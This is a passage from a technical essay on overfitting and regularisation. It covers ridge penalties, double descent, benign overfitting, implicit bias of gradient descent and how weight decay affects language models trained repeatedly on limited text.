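They also tested methods that do not choose λ by prediction error. Firth's correction, a penalty that needs no tuning because the data and the model determine its strength, gave reliable estimates in every setting. Their own method chooses λ to minimise the estimated error of the coefficients, averages the choice over random resamples of the data, and always gives a positive value. It did better than Firth's correction in the most difficult settings with 80 patients, but slightly worse with 200 or 500.

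An analyst can also fix the penalty before looking at the outcomes. If they are 95% sure that a feature multiplies the odds by something between 1/16 and 16, they can express this as a normal prior with a variance of about 2. Šinkovec and colleagues write the penalty as (λ/2) times the sum of squared coefficients, so this prior corresponds to λ = 0.5. They also cite a rule from the statistician Frank Harrell, which sets λ so that the effective number of parameters is one fifteenth of the number of cases of the rarer outcome. The cancer study had 30 patients with low-grade tumours, so this rule would allow two effective parameters.

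## Models with more parameters than examples that generalise without a penalty

Large neural networks can predict well with many more parameters than training examples and no penalty on the size of those parameters. This is the most serious objection to the standard argument, though it weakens some of the four premises more than others.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. A reduced version of the Inception network had 1,649,402 parameters, or 33 per training image. Trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images, it fitted every training label and classified 85.75% of test images correctly.

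They then replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained the same network with the same settings. It again fitted every label, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing gives with ten classes.

They also measured how much weight decay contributed when the labels were real. "Random crops" in the table means that training used randomly shifted versions of each image.

| Network | Random crops | Test accuracy with weight decay | Without |
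|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | yes | 89.05% | 89.31% |
| Small Inception | no | 86.03% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, no batch normalisation | no | 83.00% | 82.00% |
| AlexNet | yes | 81.22% | 79.66% |
| AlexNet | no | 77.36% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | no | 53.35% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | no | 50.39% | 50.51% |

Removing weight decay changed accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, and in two cases accuracy was slightly higher without it. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 89% has a sampling error of about 0.3 points, so the small differences for Inception may be due to chance.

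The effect was larger on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network reached a test accuracy of 59.80% without any explicit regularisation, 67.18% with weight decay alone, and 77.84% with weight decay, altered images and dropout together. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the unregularised network had learned a great deal. But it misclassified about 40% of test images, compared with about 22% for the same architecture with all three regularisers. If overfitting means doing worse than another available fit, the unregularised network overfitted. The experiments show that a network can generalise without a penalty, although regularisation can still improve its accuracy.

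The random-label experiment also suggests a lower bound on the network's VC dimension. Grouping the ten classes into two sets of five gives each image a random binary label. If the network can fit at least half of all such labellings of 50,000 images, the Sauer–Shelah lemma implies that its VC dimension is at least about 25,000. With d = 25,000 and m = 50,000, the VC bound given earlier is 3.4, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

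Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2m + n weights can fit any labels on m distinct examples with n features. The construction projects each input onto one direction, which gives a single number, and sorts the examples by that number. Each example has a hidden unit that switches on just below its number. If the units are added in order from the smallest number, each one can correct the output for its own example without affecting the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, the network needs 102,352 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

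These results do not contradict the first premise as a statement about the worst case. A guarantee that holds for every distribution must also hold for random labels, where the network's generalisation gap is about 90 points. However, high capacity does not imply overfitting on a particular dataset, and the fourth premise is false if it means that a penalty is always necessary.

Networks can fit random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this counts against the view that training searches only a small, simple part of what the network can represent. If that part were simple, the network could not have fitted random labels.

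### Error that falls again after a perfect fit

In the textbook account, test error first falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as it begins to overfit. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that error often peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit the training set exactly, then falls again as more are added. They named this pattern double descent.

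Their simplest case was linear regression on random features computed from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. With 10,000 training images, error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With many more features, error fell below its lowest value before the peak. For networks with ten outputs, one per digit, error peaked at about ten parameters per training image, which for 4,000 images meant about 50 hidden units.

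Beyond the peak, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues used the shortest. Suppose the only training example has features (1, 2) and target 5. The coefficients (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it exactly, and (1, 2) is the shortest vector that does. Ridge regression approaches this minimum-norm fit as λ approaches zero.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated its error exactly for independent features with unit variance, when n and m are both large. If σ² is the noise variance and ‖θ‖² is the squared length of the true coefficient vector, the expected squared error above the noise floor is

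σ² n/(m − n) when n < m,

‖θ‖² (1 − m/n) + σ² m/(n − m) when n > m.

The terms containing σ² are variance, and the term containing ‖θ‖² is squared bias. The table sets σ² and ‖θ‖² to 1.

| Features per example, n/m | Squared bias | Variance | Error above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10.00 | 10.09 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
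| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

The same formulas imply that more data can increase the error. With 500 features, going from 250 training examples to 450 raises it from 1.5 to 9.1.

The second descent is less impressive here than on MNIST. With this weak signal, always predicting zero gives an error of 1.0, and the minimum-norm fit never does better than that once n exceeds m. With a stronger signal, ‖θ‖² = 5, the error at two features per example is 3.5, which is lower than the 5.0 from predicting zero but well above the 1.0 at half a feature per example.

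### Why the peak comes where parameters equal examples

Without a penalty, the coefficient along a principal direction of the training inputs has variance σ²/s², where s² is the sum of the inputs' squared coordinates along that direction, as in ridge regression. The coefficient is therefore very uncertain when the inputs barely vary along that direction.

With 100 examples and 50 independent, normally distributed features, the smallest s² is about 9. With 200 features, the smallest nonzero s² is about 17. With exactly 100 features, it is on the order of 0.01, which gives one coefficient a variance of around 100σ². When examples outnumber features, the extra examples average out the noise. When features outnumber examples, the fit can spread the correction for each noisy label over many coefficients. When the numbers are equal, only one exact fit exists, however large its coefficients have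 to be.

The length of the fitted coefficient vector follows the same pattern. For the table's setting, Hastie and colleagues' formula gives a squared length of 10.9 at 1.1 features per example, 1.5 at 2 and 0.2 at 10. Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to this decrease, because adding features allows exact fits that have shorter coefficient vectors and are usually smoother. When they fitted ten points on a line using random ReLU features, increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled length of the coefficient vector from about 695 to about 159.

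A short coefficient vector only partly explains why these models generalise. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly, first from raw pixels and then from features that detect local edges and textures. The second fit had a longer coefficient vector (390 against 220) but half the test error (0.6% against 1.2%). This does not contradict the explanation, because lengths are hard to compare across different sets of features, but it does mean that length alone cannot rank models.

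Double descent weakens the case for using the second and third premises to predict overfitting. Beyond the peak, test error falls as features are added, even though the number of parameters W and the VC dimension d keep rising.

### When fitting the noise is harmless

In the table, the minimum-norm fit is never close to optimal. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it can be. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions in the population, and define two measures of how many directions remain after the first k:

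r_k = (the sum of vᵢ over i > k) / v_(k+1)

R_k = (the sum of vᵢ over i > k)² / (the sum of vᵢ² over i > k)

If all the remaining variances are equal, both measures equal the number of remaining directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times m. Up to constant factors, the error caused by label noise is then

σ² (k*/m + m/R_k*),

provided that k* is a small enough fraction of m. Otherwise the error is at least a constant fraction of σ². Bartlett and colleagues call the overfitting benign if, as m grows, three ratios all approach zero: r₀/m, k*/m and m/R_k*. In words, the total variance must be small compared with m when the largest variance is 1, only a few directions may have high variance, and the remaining weak directions must greatly outnumber the examples.

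For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, ten directions with variance 1, and a million with variance 0.0001. Then r₀ = 110, k* = 10 and R₁₀ = 1,000,000, so the three ratios are 0.11, 0.01 and 0.001. The noise causes an error of around 0.011σ², ignoring the constants, even though the model fits every noisy label exactly.

The weak directions act as a ridge penalty on the strong ones. Their variances add up to 100, and because there are so many of them, they can fit any pattern of label noise of a given size with coefficients of nearly the same overall length. The fit therefore treats the ten strong directions almost as ridge regression with λ = 100 would. Since s² is about 1,000 in those directions, the fit keeps about 91% of each strong coefficient. The million weak coefficients fit the rest of each training label. They hardly affect predictions for new inputs, because those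 inputs vary little in any weak direction and don't share any training example's particular combination of values in those directions.

This also explains how the best penalty can be zero. Hastie and colleagues studied features that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities. In the version they computed, error fell steadily as they added features beyond the peak, and with enough features no positive ridge penalty improved on the minimum-norm fit. Hoerl and Kennard's theorem that some positive penalty always helps does not apply here, because it assumes the unpenalised fit is unbiased. So the fourth premise is not a universal rule about explicit penalties, even in linear regression.

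The conditions are hard to meet, however. If the variances are fixed and there are infinitely many directions, the variances must fall almost as slowly as 1/k, with just enough extra decay to keep their sum finite. Variances proportional to k^(−a) for any fixed a > 1 fall too fast for overfitting to be benign. Benign overfitting is much easier to get with a finite number of features that grows faster than m. Bartlett and colleagues add that their assumptions do not hold for deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models.

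### Harmless, moderate and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, argue that overfitting harms most interpolating networks but is not disastrous. They classify methods by their test error as the number of noisily labelled examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value. It is tempered if the error levels off above that value but remains better than guessing in classification, or finite in regression. It is catastrophic if the error approaches that of guessing in classification, or grows without limit in regression.

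Kernel regression, which is linear regression on a usually infinite list of features computed from the inputs, can show all three. If the variance of the i-th feature is proportional to i^(−a), with a > 1, the exact fit's squared error approaches aσ², where σ² is the minimum possible error. For one common kernel, a is 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of input features, so with ten input features the exact fit's error is 10% above the minimum. The Gaussian kernel's variances fall much faster, and its exact fit is catastrophic. A fixed ridge penalty makes either kernel benign. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it.

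Mallinar and colleagues then trained image networks on partly flipped labels. Networks trained until they fitted every label were tempered. Their error on correctly labelled test images rose by roughly one percentage point for each percentage point of training labels flipped, and more data did not remove this error. Networks were close to benign when training was stopped at the best moment. This evidence favours the fourth premise when labels are noisy, if early stopping counts as a way to prevent overfitting. The experiments used datasets of moderate size, and the results may differ for much larger models.

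Harmless overfitting may be practically impossible for some models, such as diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise from them. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that these models cannot both overfit and generalise well unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Their error follows the traditional U-shaped curve. This shows that double descent does not occur in all large networks, though it does not bear directly on the first premise, because diffusion models are generative.

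### The solution that gradient descent reaches

Zhang's networks had no penalty on large weights, but training can still favour a solution with small weights. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls this effect implicit regularisation.

In linear regression, each step of gradient descent changes the coefficients by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the coefficients start at zero, they remain such a sum. The only exact fit of this form is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, so gradient descent finds it even though the objective has no penalty on the norm.

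In logistic regression on separable data, the weights grow without limit, but the direction of the weight vector still settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps, with a small enough step size, the weights are

θ(t) = θ̂ log t + a remainder that grows far more slowly,

where θ̂ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side. This is the maximum-margin classifier that a support vector machine finds.

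This happens because, under log loss, a correctly classified example pulls less on the weights as its score grows. An example with a score of 5 on the correct side pulls with a strength of about e⁻⁵, and one with a score of 10 pulls with about e⁻¹⁰, which is about 150 times weaker. If the weights double, the scores become 10 and 20, and the second example's pull is about 22,000 times weaker than the first's. As the weights keep growing, only the examples closest to the boundary affect its direction, and their pulls move it towards the largest margin.

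The weights approach the maximum-margin direction very slowly. The training loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log t. Halving the distance that remains after a million steps takes about a trillion steps. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why continuing to train can improve a classifier long after it has stopped making mistakes on the training set. The loss on held-out examples may rise at the same time, because larger weights make the remaining wrong predictions more confident.

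The solution that training reaches depends on the training method. Changing one weight at a time, in small steps, leads to the largest margin relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values, an effect similar to that of an L1 penalty. Adaptive methods such as Adam lead to other solutions.

An implicit preference helps only if it suits the problem. In Ng's artificial problem, gradient descent from zero would approach the maximum-margin classifier. That method is rotation-invariant, so the earlier lower bound of about 43% error applies to it. The unregularised model would still overfit badly. Soudry and colleagues' theorem is mainly about linear models, so it suggests why deep networks might generalise but doesn't prove that they do.

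### Stopping early

In linear regression, early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty. If gradient descent starts from zero with step size η, then after t steps the coefficient along each principal direction is its final value multiplied by

1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ.

Coefficients in directions with large s² approach their final values first. In the earlier ridge example, s² was 100 in every direction, and the best penalty, λ = 50, kept two thirds of each coefficient. Ten steps of gradient descent with η = 0.001 keep 65%. In a direction with s² = 1, the same ten steps would keep 1% of the coefficient, and the ridge penalty would keep 2%. The formulas differ, but both methods shrink most the coefficients that the data determine least precisely.

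Zhang and colleagues found that early stopping could have improved test accuracy on ImageNet, but they saw no benefit on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the unregularised network's test accuracy peaked at 63.16% during training and ended at 59.80%. With weight decay alone, it peaked at 72.57% and ended at 67.18%. They read these peaks off the test data, so the differences between peak and final accuracy are the most that early stopping could have added.

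The model we get from an unregularised objective also depends on the starting point, the training method and the number of steps, and each of these can partly replace a penalty. The fourth premise is therefore easier to defend if it refers to some preference among fits rather than specifically to a penalty in the objective.

### A well-chosen penalty removes the peak

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) showed that the peak in test error occurs when there is too little regularisation. For linear regression with independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, the paper proved that the average test error of ridge regression with the best λ never increases with more examples.

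The proof is short. The best λ is nσ²/‖θ‖², whatever the number of examples. With this λ, the expected error above the noise floor is the average over training sets of

the sum over all n directions of σ² / (s² + nσ²/‖θ‖²).

If we add an example and list the values of s² in order, none of them falls, so no term in the sum rises.

For the five ratios in the double descent table, the best penalty reduces the error of the minimum-norm fit from 1.00 to 0.41, 9.00 to 0.59, 10.09 to 0.64, 1.50 to 0.78 and 1.01 to 0.95. The penalty reduces error most near the peak and very little at ten features per example.

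Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that error does not rise with model size when the model's inputs are a growing number of random combinations of a fixed set of features. In experiments with convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, test error with the best weight decay fell almost steadily as the networks grew wider. The best weight decay differed between widths, so a single default value would not have removed the peak.

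An extra example can raise the expected error of ridge regression even with the best choice of λ. In a problem with one precise feature and one rarely seen but very noisy feature, the error rose from about 8.16 with one example to about 8.18 with two. The same λ applied to both features, although they needed very different amounts of shrinkage.

These results support the fourth premise where it matters most, which is when the numbers of parameters and examples are similar.

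### Can VC theory predict the curve?

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, argue that critics have applied VC theory to the wrong quantity. For a linear classifier on N fixed features, with all inputs of length at most 1, they take the VC dimension to be at most

min(‖w‖², N) + 1,

where ‖w‖² is the squared length of the weight vector. With few features, N is the smaller number, and it grows as features are added. Beyond the peak, ‖w‖² becomes the smaller number, and it falls. Putting this estimate into a VC bound gives a curve with two descents.

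They tested this on 800 MNIST images of the digits 5 and 8, using random features with least squares and with support vector machines. The predicted curves followed the shape of the measured ones. When they corrupted some labels, the weights grew, the second descent flattened, and the best small model did better than the large ones.

The explanation is reasonable, but it differs from the VC theory in the standard argument. As shown earlier, limiting the length of the weights does not change which points a linear classifier can shatter. The estimate applies to shattering with a margin, so it resembles Bartlett's fat-shattering dimension. Lee and Cherkassky therefore give up the second premise, that the VC dimension d grows with W, to keep a version of the first.

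Their numerical fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. They replaced the constants 4 and 2 in the proven bound with 3 and 1, which they consider more realistic. For a dimension of 10 and 800 examples, this lowers the bound from about 32% to 20%, but the result is no longer a guarantee. They also scaled each feature to lie between −1 and 1 to keep the inputs within a sphere of radius 1, as their estimate requires. But an input with N features can then have a length of up to √N, or about 28 for 800 features, so the inputs may not lie within that sphere.

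### Counting the parameters that the labels determine

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) object in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the horizontal axis of a double descent plot often combines two ways of adding parameters.

Decision trees are the clearest case. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree, and when it could grow no further, they added parameters by averaging more trees. As leaves are added, error either follows a U-shaped curve or falls steadily. As trees are added, it falls. The peak in error appears at the switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

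In linear regression with more features than the m training examples, the minimum-norm fit is provably equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step uses the inputs alone to find the m directions they span, and the second fits m coefficients to the labels by ordinary least squares. Features beyond the first m therefore improve the choice of directions without adding coefficients that must be fitted to the labels.

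Curth and colleagues propose an effective number of parameters for new inputs. Each prediction of the models they study is a weighted sum of the training labels. Their measure is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the new inputs and multiplied by the number of training examples, m. With 100 examples and independent features of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues' formulas imply that this number falls from about 1,000 at 1.1 features per example to 100 at 2 and 11 at 10, while the raw count rises from 110 to 1,000. The error curves in Curth and colleagues' experiments return to the traditional U shape when plotted against the effective number.

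This makes the second and third premises less reliable as practical guides, because W no longer measures how freely the labels can influence predictions. It also suggests that the traditional trade-off still holds if we measure complexity differently. Curth and colleagues argue this for trees, boosting and linear regression, but not for deep networks.

### Where uniform convergence fails

The proofs behind the first premise rely on uniform convergence, so they have to cover every classifier in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that such proofs can fail to explain generalisation even when they cover only the classifiers that the training method is likely to return.

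Their argument applies to a linear classifier. Suppose there are 100 training examples, a relevant signal and about 100,000 noise features whose values are equally likely to be positive or negative. The weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. We can scale the features so that the signal moves every example's score 4 units towards its correct side, while the noise features add a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier then misclassifies about 3 new examples in 100,000. A training example's score moves another 32 units towards the correct side, because its own noise features helped to set the weights.

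Reversing the sign of every noise feature in the training set, while keeping the labels, gives a new set that is exactly as likely as the original. On each new example, the 32 units count against the correct label and the total score is about −28, so the same classifier gets all 100 wrong, although its true error is almost zero. A uniform bound must cover this classifier on this typical sample, so it cannot be much below 100%.

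Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), defines the tightest form of uniform convergence and shows that it is uninformative in the settings studied. The thesis adds that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The first premise still holds in the worst case, but its usual proof, which relies on uniform convergence, cannot explain why some unregularised models do well.

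### Guarantees that depend on the fit

Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that established theory can already explain harmless overfitting and double descent, and that neither is unique to neural networks. The model class can be as flexible as we like, provided learning has a soft preference for simple functions that fit the data.

One bound of this kind changes a single step in the earlier argument for a finite list of classifiers. That argument divided the allowed failure probability δ equally among N classifiers. We can instead give each classifier h its own share P(h), chosen before seeing the data, with the shares adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m examples then has an error of at most

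(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

We can give larger shares to classifiers with shorter descriptions by setting P(h) = 2⁻ᵇ for a classifier h that takes b bits to describe. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a classifier that fits them all perfectly and takes 10,000 bits to describe has an error of at most 14%.

This bound can differ between Zhang's two experiments. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten classes typically takes at least 166,000 bits to describe, because anyone with the images could recover the labels from that description. The bound is then about 2.3, which guarantees nothing. A network trained on true labels could have a much shorter description, even with the same architecture, number of parameters and VC dimension. The random-label experiment therefore shows that the network can represent complex functions, but training may still find a simple one when the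 data allow it.

The hard part is showing that a particular trained network has a short description. The small Inception network's parameters take about 53 million bits when stored directly as 32-bit numbers, which is far too many for a useful bound. The guarantee also depends on which fit training produces, so we cannot use it to calculate in advance how many examples to collect, which was the purpose of the first three premises.

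## Weight decay in language models trained on limited text

Language models are a newer test of the fourth premise, because good training text is becoming scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for training grows fourfold. Developers can respond by training on the same text several times, but this greatly changes how much weight decay they should use.

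### Next-token prediction as classification

An autoregressive language model reads text from left to right and predicts each token from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_(T−1))

Training minimises the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, x_(t−1)) (Gao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*). This is the log loss of a classifier whose input is the preceding text and whose label is the next token. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of labels, compared with two in logistic regression. If a model gave each of 32,000 tokens the same probability, its loss would be 10.4. A loss of 3.43 means the correct token typically gets a probability of about 3%.

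The predictions together form a generative model of text, but each one is a discriminative problem. The standard argument therefore applies, with m as the number of distinct tokens in the training text and W as the number of parameters. The fit is imperfect because neighbouring tokens share most of their context and so are not independent examples.

### One pass or many

In a single pass over fresh text, every batch is new to the model, so the loss on that batch is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text. Each training step therefore directly reduces the expected loss on new text. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained a 124-million-parameter model this way and found a generalisation gap close to zero even without weight decay.

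Even after a single pass, a language model can have a lower loss on its training text than on held-out text. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, measured this gap in finished 1-billion-parameter models that had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a tiny share of the available corpus. The gap shrank steadily as weight decay increased. However, the held-out loss was lowest at a weight decay of λ = 0.6, and stronger decay raised it while still narrowing the gap.

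From the second pass onwards, the model can lower its training loss by memorising text it has already seen. Gao and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter model for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens, with weight decay λ at the common default of 0.1. Its validation loss (the loss on held-out text) began to rise after about 28 passes, but its accuracy on other tasks began to fall only after about 84.

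Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter autoregressive models with and without weight decay, using either one pass over 96 billion fresh tokens or 96 passes over 1 billion tokens. Removing weight decay made the loss fall faster on fresh text, but severely worsened both the validation loss and the benchmark scores on repeated text.

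### Two roles of weight decay

Many language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times λ. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and λ = 0.1, this fraction is 0.002%. After 10,000 such steps, a weight that received no other updates would keep 82% of its original size, compared with 14% if λ were 1.

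Weight decay can reduce overfitting, but it can also help optimisation. D'Angelo and colleagues studied its effect on optimisation in single-pass training. Decay keeps weight vectors short, so each step changes their direction more, much as a higher learning rate would. For example, a step of length 1 at right angles to a weight vector turns it by about 0.6 degrees if the vector has length 100, and by about 1.1 degrees if it has length 50. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without decay but adjusted its learning rate to produce the same relative step sizes, they reproduced the whole loss curve of the model with decay.

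In earlier work, weight decay reportedly reduced the final training loss only slightly, by about 0.02, and the benefit appeared mainly towards the end of training. This may be why Ni and colleagues saw faster progress without decay, since a model trained with decay can be behind for most of a run and still finish with a lower loss.

Decay also made training more stable at low numerical precision. The bfloat16 number format, which is standard for language models, keeps only 7 bits for the fraction. With a learning rate of 0.001 and no decay, all the bfloat16 runs by D'Angelo and colleagues broke down late in training. Adding decay prevented this, as did using 32-bit numbers.

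They concluded that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", although they wrote "seldom" instead of "never" in their closing section. They did find that decay reduces test error in image networks trained for many passes. But networks with the same training loss and weight norm had different test errors when their learning rates differed, so limiting the weight norm could not fully explain the improvement. They proposed that decay stops the training loss from reaching zero, which preserves the random variation between training batches. They suggested that this variation steers training towards functions less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

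Their language-model experiments covered only single-pass training. Later work on repeated text shows that weight decay can greatly reduce overfitting in language models too, but does not establish whether this happens because of the size of the weights or the path that training takes.

### Tuning weight decay for 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues asked how low the validation loss can go when text is limited but computing power is not. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With weight decay set to λ = 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even though they had tuned the learning rate and number of passes over the text for each size. More parameters led to more overfitting, as the standard argument predicts.

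They then tuned λ as well. The last column of the table comes from their fitted curve.

| Parameters | Passes | Learning rate | Best λ | Fitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.003 | 0.8 | 3.78 |
| 300 million | 16 | 0.003 | 1.6 | 3.60 |
| 600 million | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 3.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 3.47 |

With this tuning, loss fell steadily as models grew, in line with the earlier result that a well-chosen L2 penalty can remove the double descent peak. With W in billions, the fitted curve is

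loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / W^1.02.

The largest model had seven parameters for every distinct token, yet it performed best of the four. The curve implies that even an infinitely large model would reach only 3.43. This limit is extrapolated from four points using a formula with three adjustable numbers, so a good fit is weak evidence for the formula. Repeating the analysis with different random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02. The improvement does not depend on extrapolation, because the default recipe would have needed about 2.1 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion model.

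The best λ seems to rise with model size, but this is partly because the learning rate falls as models grow. AdamW's shrinkage per step depends on the product of the two, which does not rise steadily with model size. At peak learning rates, the product is 0.0024, 0.0048, 0.0032 and 0.0032 for the four models, whereas the default λ would give only 0.0001 to 0.0003. D'Angelo and colleagues also found that image networks with the same product had similar test errors. A value of λ from one study is therefore of little use in another unless the learning rates are similar.

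### Ensembles need less decay

Kim and colleagues also trained several models of the same size, differing only in their starting weights and the order of the data, and averaged their log-probabilities. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With more models, the ensemble's loss approached 3.34.

The best settings for a single model were not the best for a large ensemble. Roughly halving the weight decay and doubling the number of passes made each member overfit more but lowered the ensemble's limit to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that members trained this way pick up different useful features of the text. Another possible explanation is the balance between bias and variance. Averaging already cancels some of the random variation from training, as with the voting learners described earlier, so each member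 needs less decay.

They estimate that the loss would fall to 3.17 if the size and number of models in the ensemble could grow without limit, compared with 3.75 for the best model under the default recipe. They call that recipe unregularised, although it uses a weight decay of λ = 0.1. The 3.17 estimate is less certain than the others because it comes from fitting a curve to limits that were themselves estimated by curve fitting. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the loss that the default recipe would reach with 3.75 times as much text.

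An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single model can keep most of the gain. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight 300-million-parameter models and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained in the ordinary way.

### A law for repeated text

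Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how overfitting depends on model size, the amount of text and repetition. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. If R is the number of passes after the first, the simplest version of their law is

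loss = E + A/W^α + B/(m(1 + R))^β + P · R · W/m.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by too little training. These three terms make up the established Chinchilla scaling law, with repeated tokens counted as new. The fourth term is the loss added by overfitting. Repeating text therefore lowers the third term and raises the fourth.

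In an earlier law by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), tokens become less valuable as they are repeated, but repetition can never do harm. That law explained 58% of the variation in loss across Lovelace and colleagues' repeated-text runs with λ = 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues' own law explained 95%, although it adds only P to the Chinchilla formula.

They fitted the law separately for four strengths of weight decay, λ. The overfitting coefficient P was 0.0231 at λ = 0.1, 0.0129 at 0.5, 0.0071 at 1.0 and 0.0008 at 3.0. Raising λ from the default of 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. Switching to a more heavily filtered set of web pages changed P by only 5%.

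A more flexible version of the law, with four adjustable numbers in the last term, fits better still. In that version, the cost of overfitting grows faster than in proportion to R, so later repetitions do more damage than early ones. The fitted formulas give these losses for 250 million parameters and 100 million distinct tokens:

| Passes | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 4.38 |
| 2 | 3.91 | 3.90 |
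| 4 | 3.60 | 3.59 |
| 8 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| 16 | 3.95 | 3.51 |

Up to four passes over the text, the strength of weight decay hardly matters here. At 16 passes, the model with default decay has lost about half of its gain from repetition, while the other model is only slightly worse than at its best.

Strong decay raises the loss when text is plentiful. For the same model trained once on 5 billion fresh tokens, the formulas give a loss of 2.85 with λ = 0.1 and 2.99 with λ = 1.0. The best λ therefore rises with the amount of computation and falls with the amount of distinct text.

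Lovelace and colleagues tested the law on new runs. With 250 million distinct tokens, it predicted that λ = 1.0 would start to outperform λ = 0.1 at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At roughly three times that budget, they trained a model at each strength, using the size and number of passes that the law predicted to be best. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 20.3 with λ = 1.0 and 23.1 with the default of 0.1. With 500 million tokens and a budget near the predicted crossover, the perplexities were almost equal, at 18.8 with λ = 1.0 and 18.5 with the default.

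### Comparison with the classical ratio

The overfitting term contains W/m, the number of parameters per distinct token, which is the inverse of the classical ratio of examples to parameters. The generalisation gap in unpenalised linear regression is also proportional to W/m, and a ridge penalty narrows it by lowering the effective number of parameters. Weight decay acts similarly in the fitted law, because it lowers P while W and m stay the same. It does not change the upper bounds on a transformer's VC dimension, so those bounds cannot explain the 70% fall.

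The classical argument does not apply to a single pass over the data, because it concerns a model that minimises its training error, and one pass leaves that error far above its minimum. With one pass (R = 0), the overfitting term is zero, even for a model with a billion parameters trained on 50 million tokens, which is 20 parameters per token.

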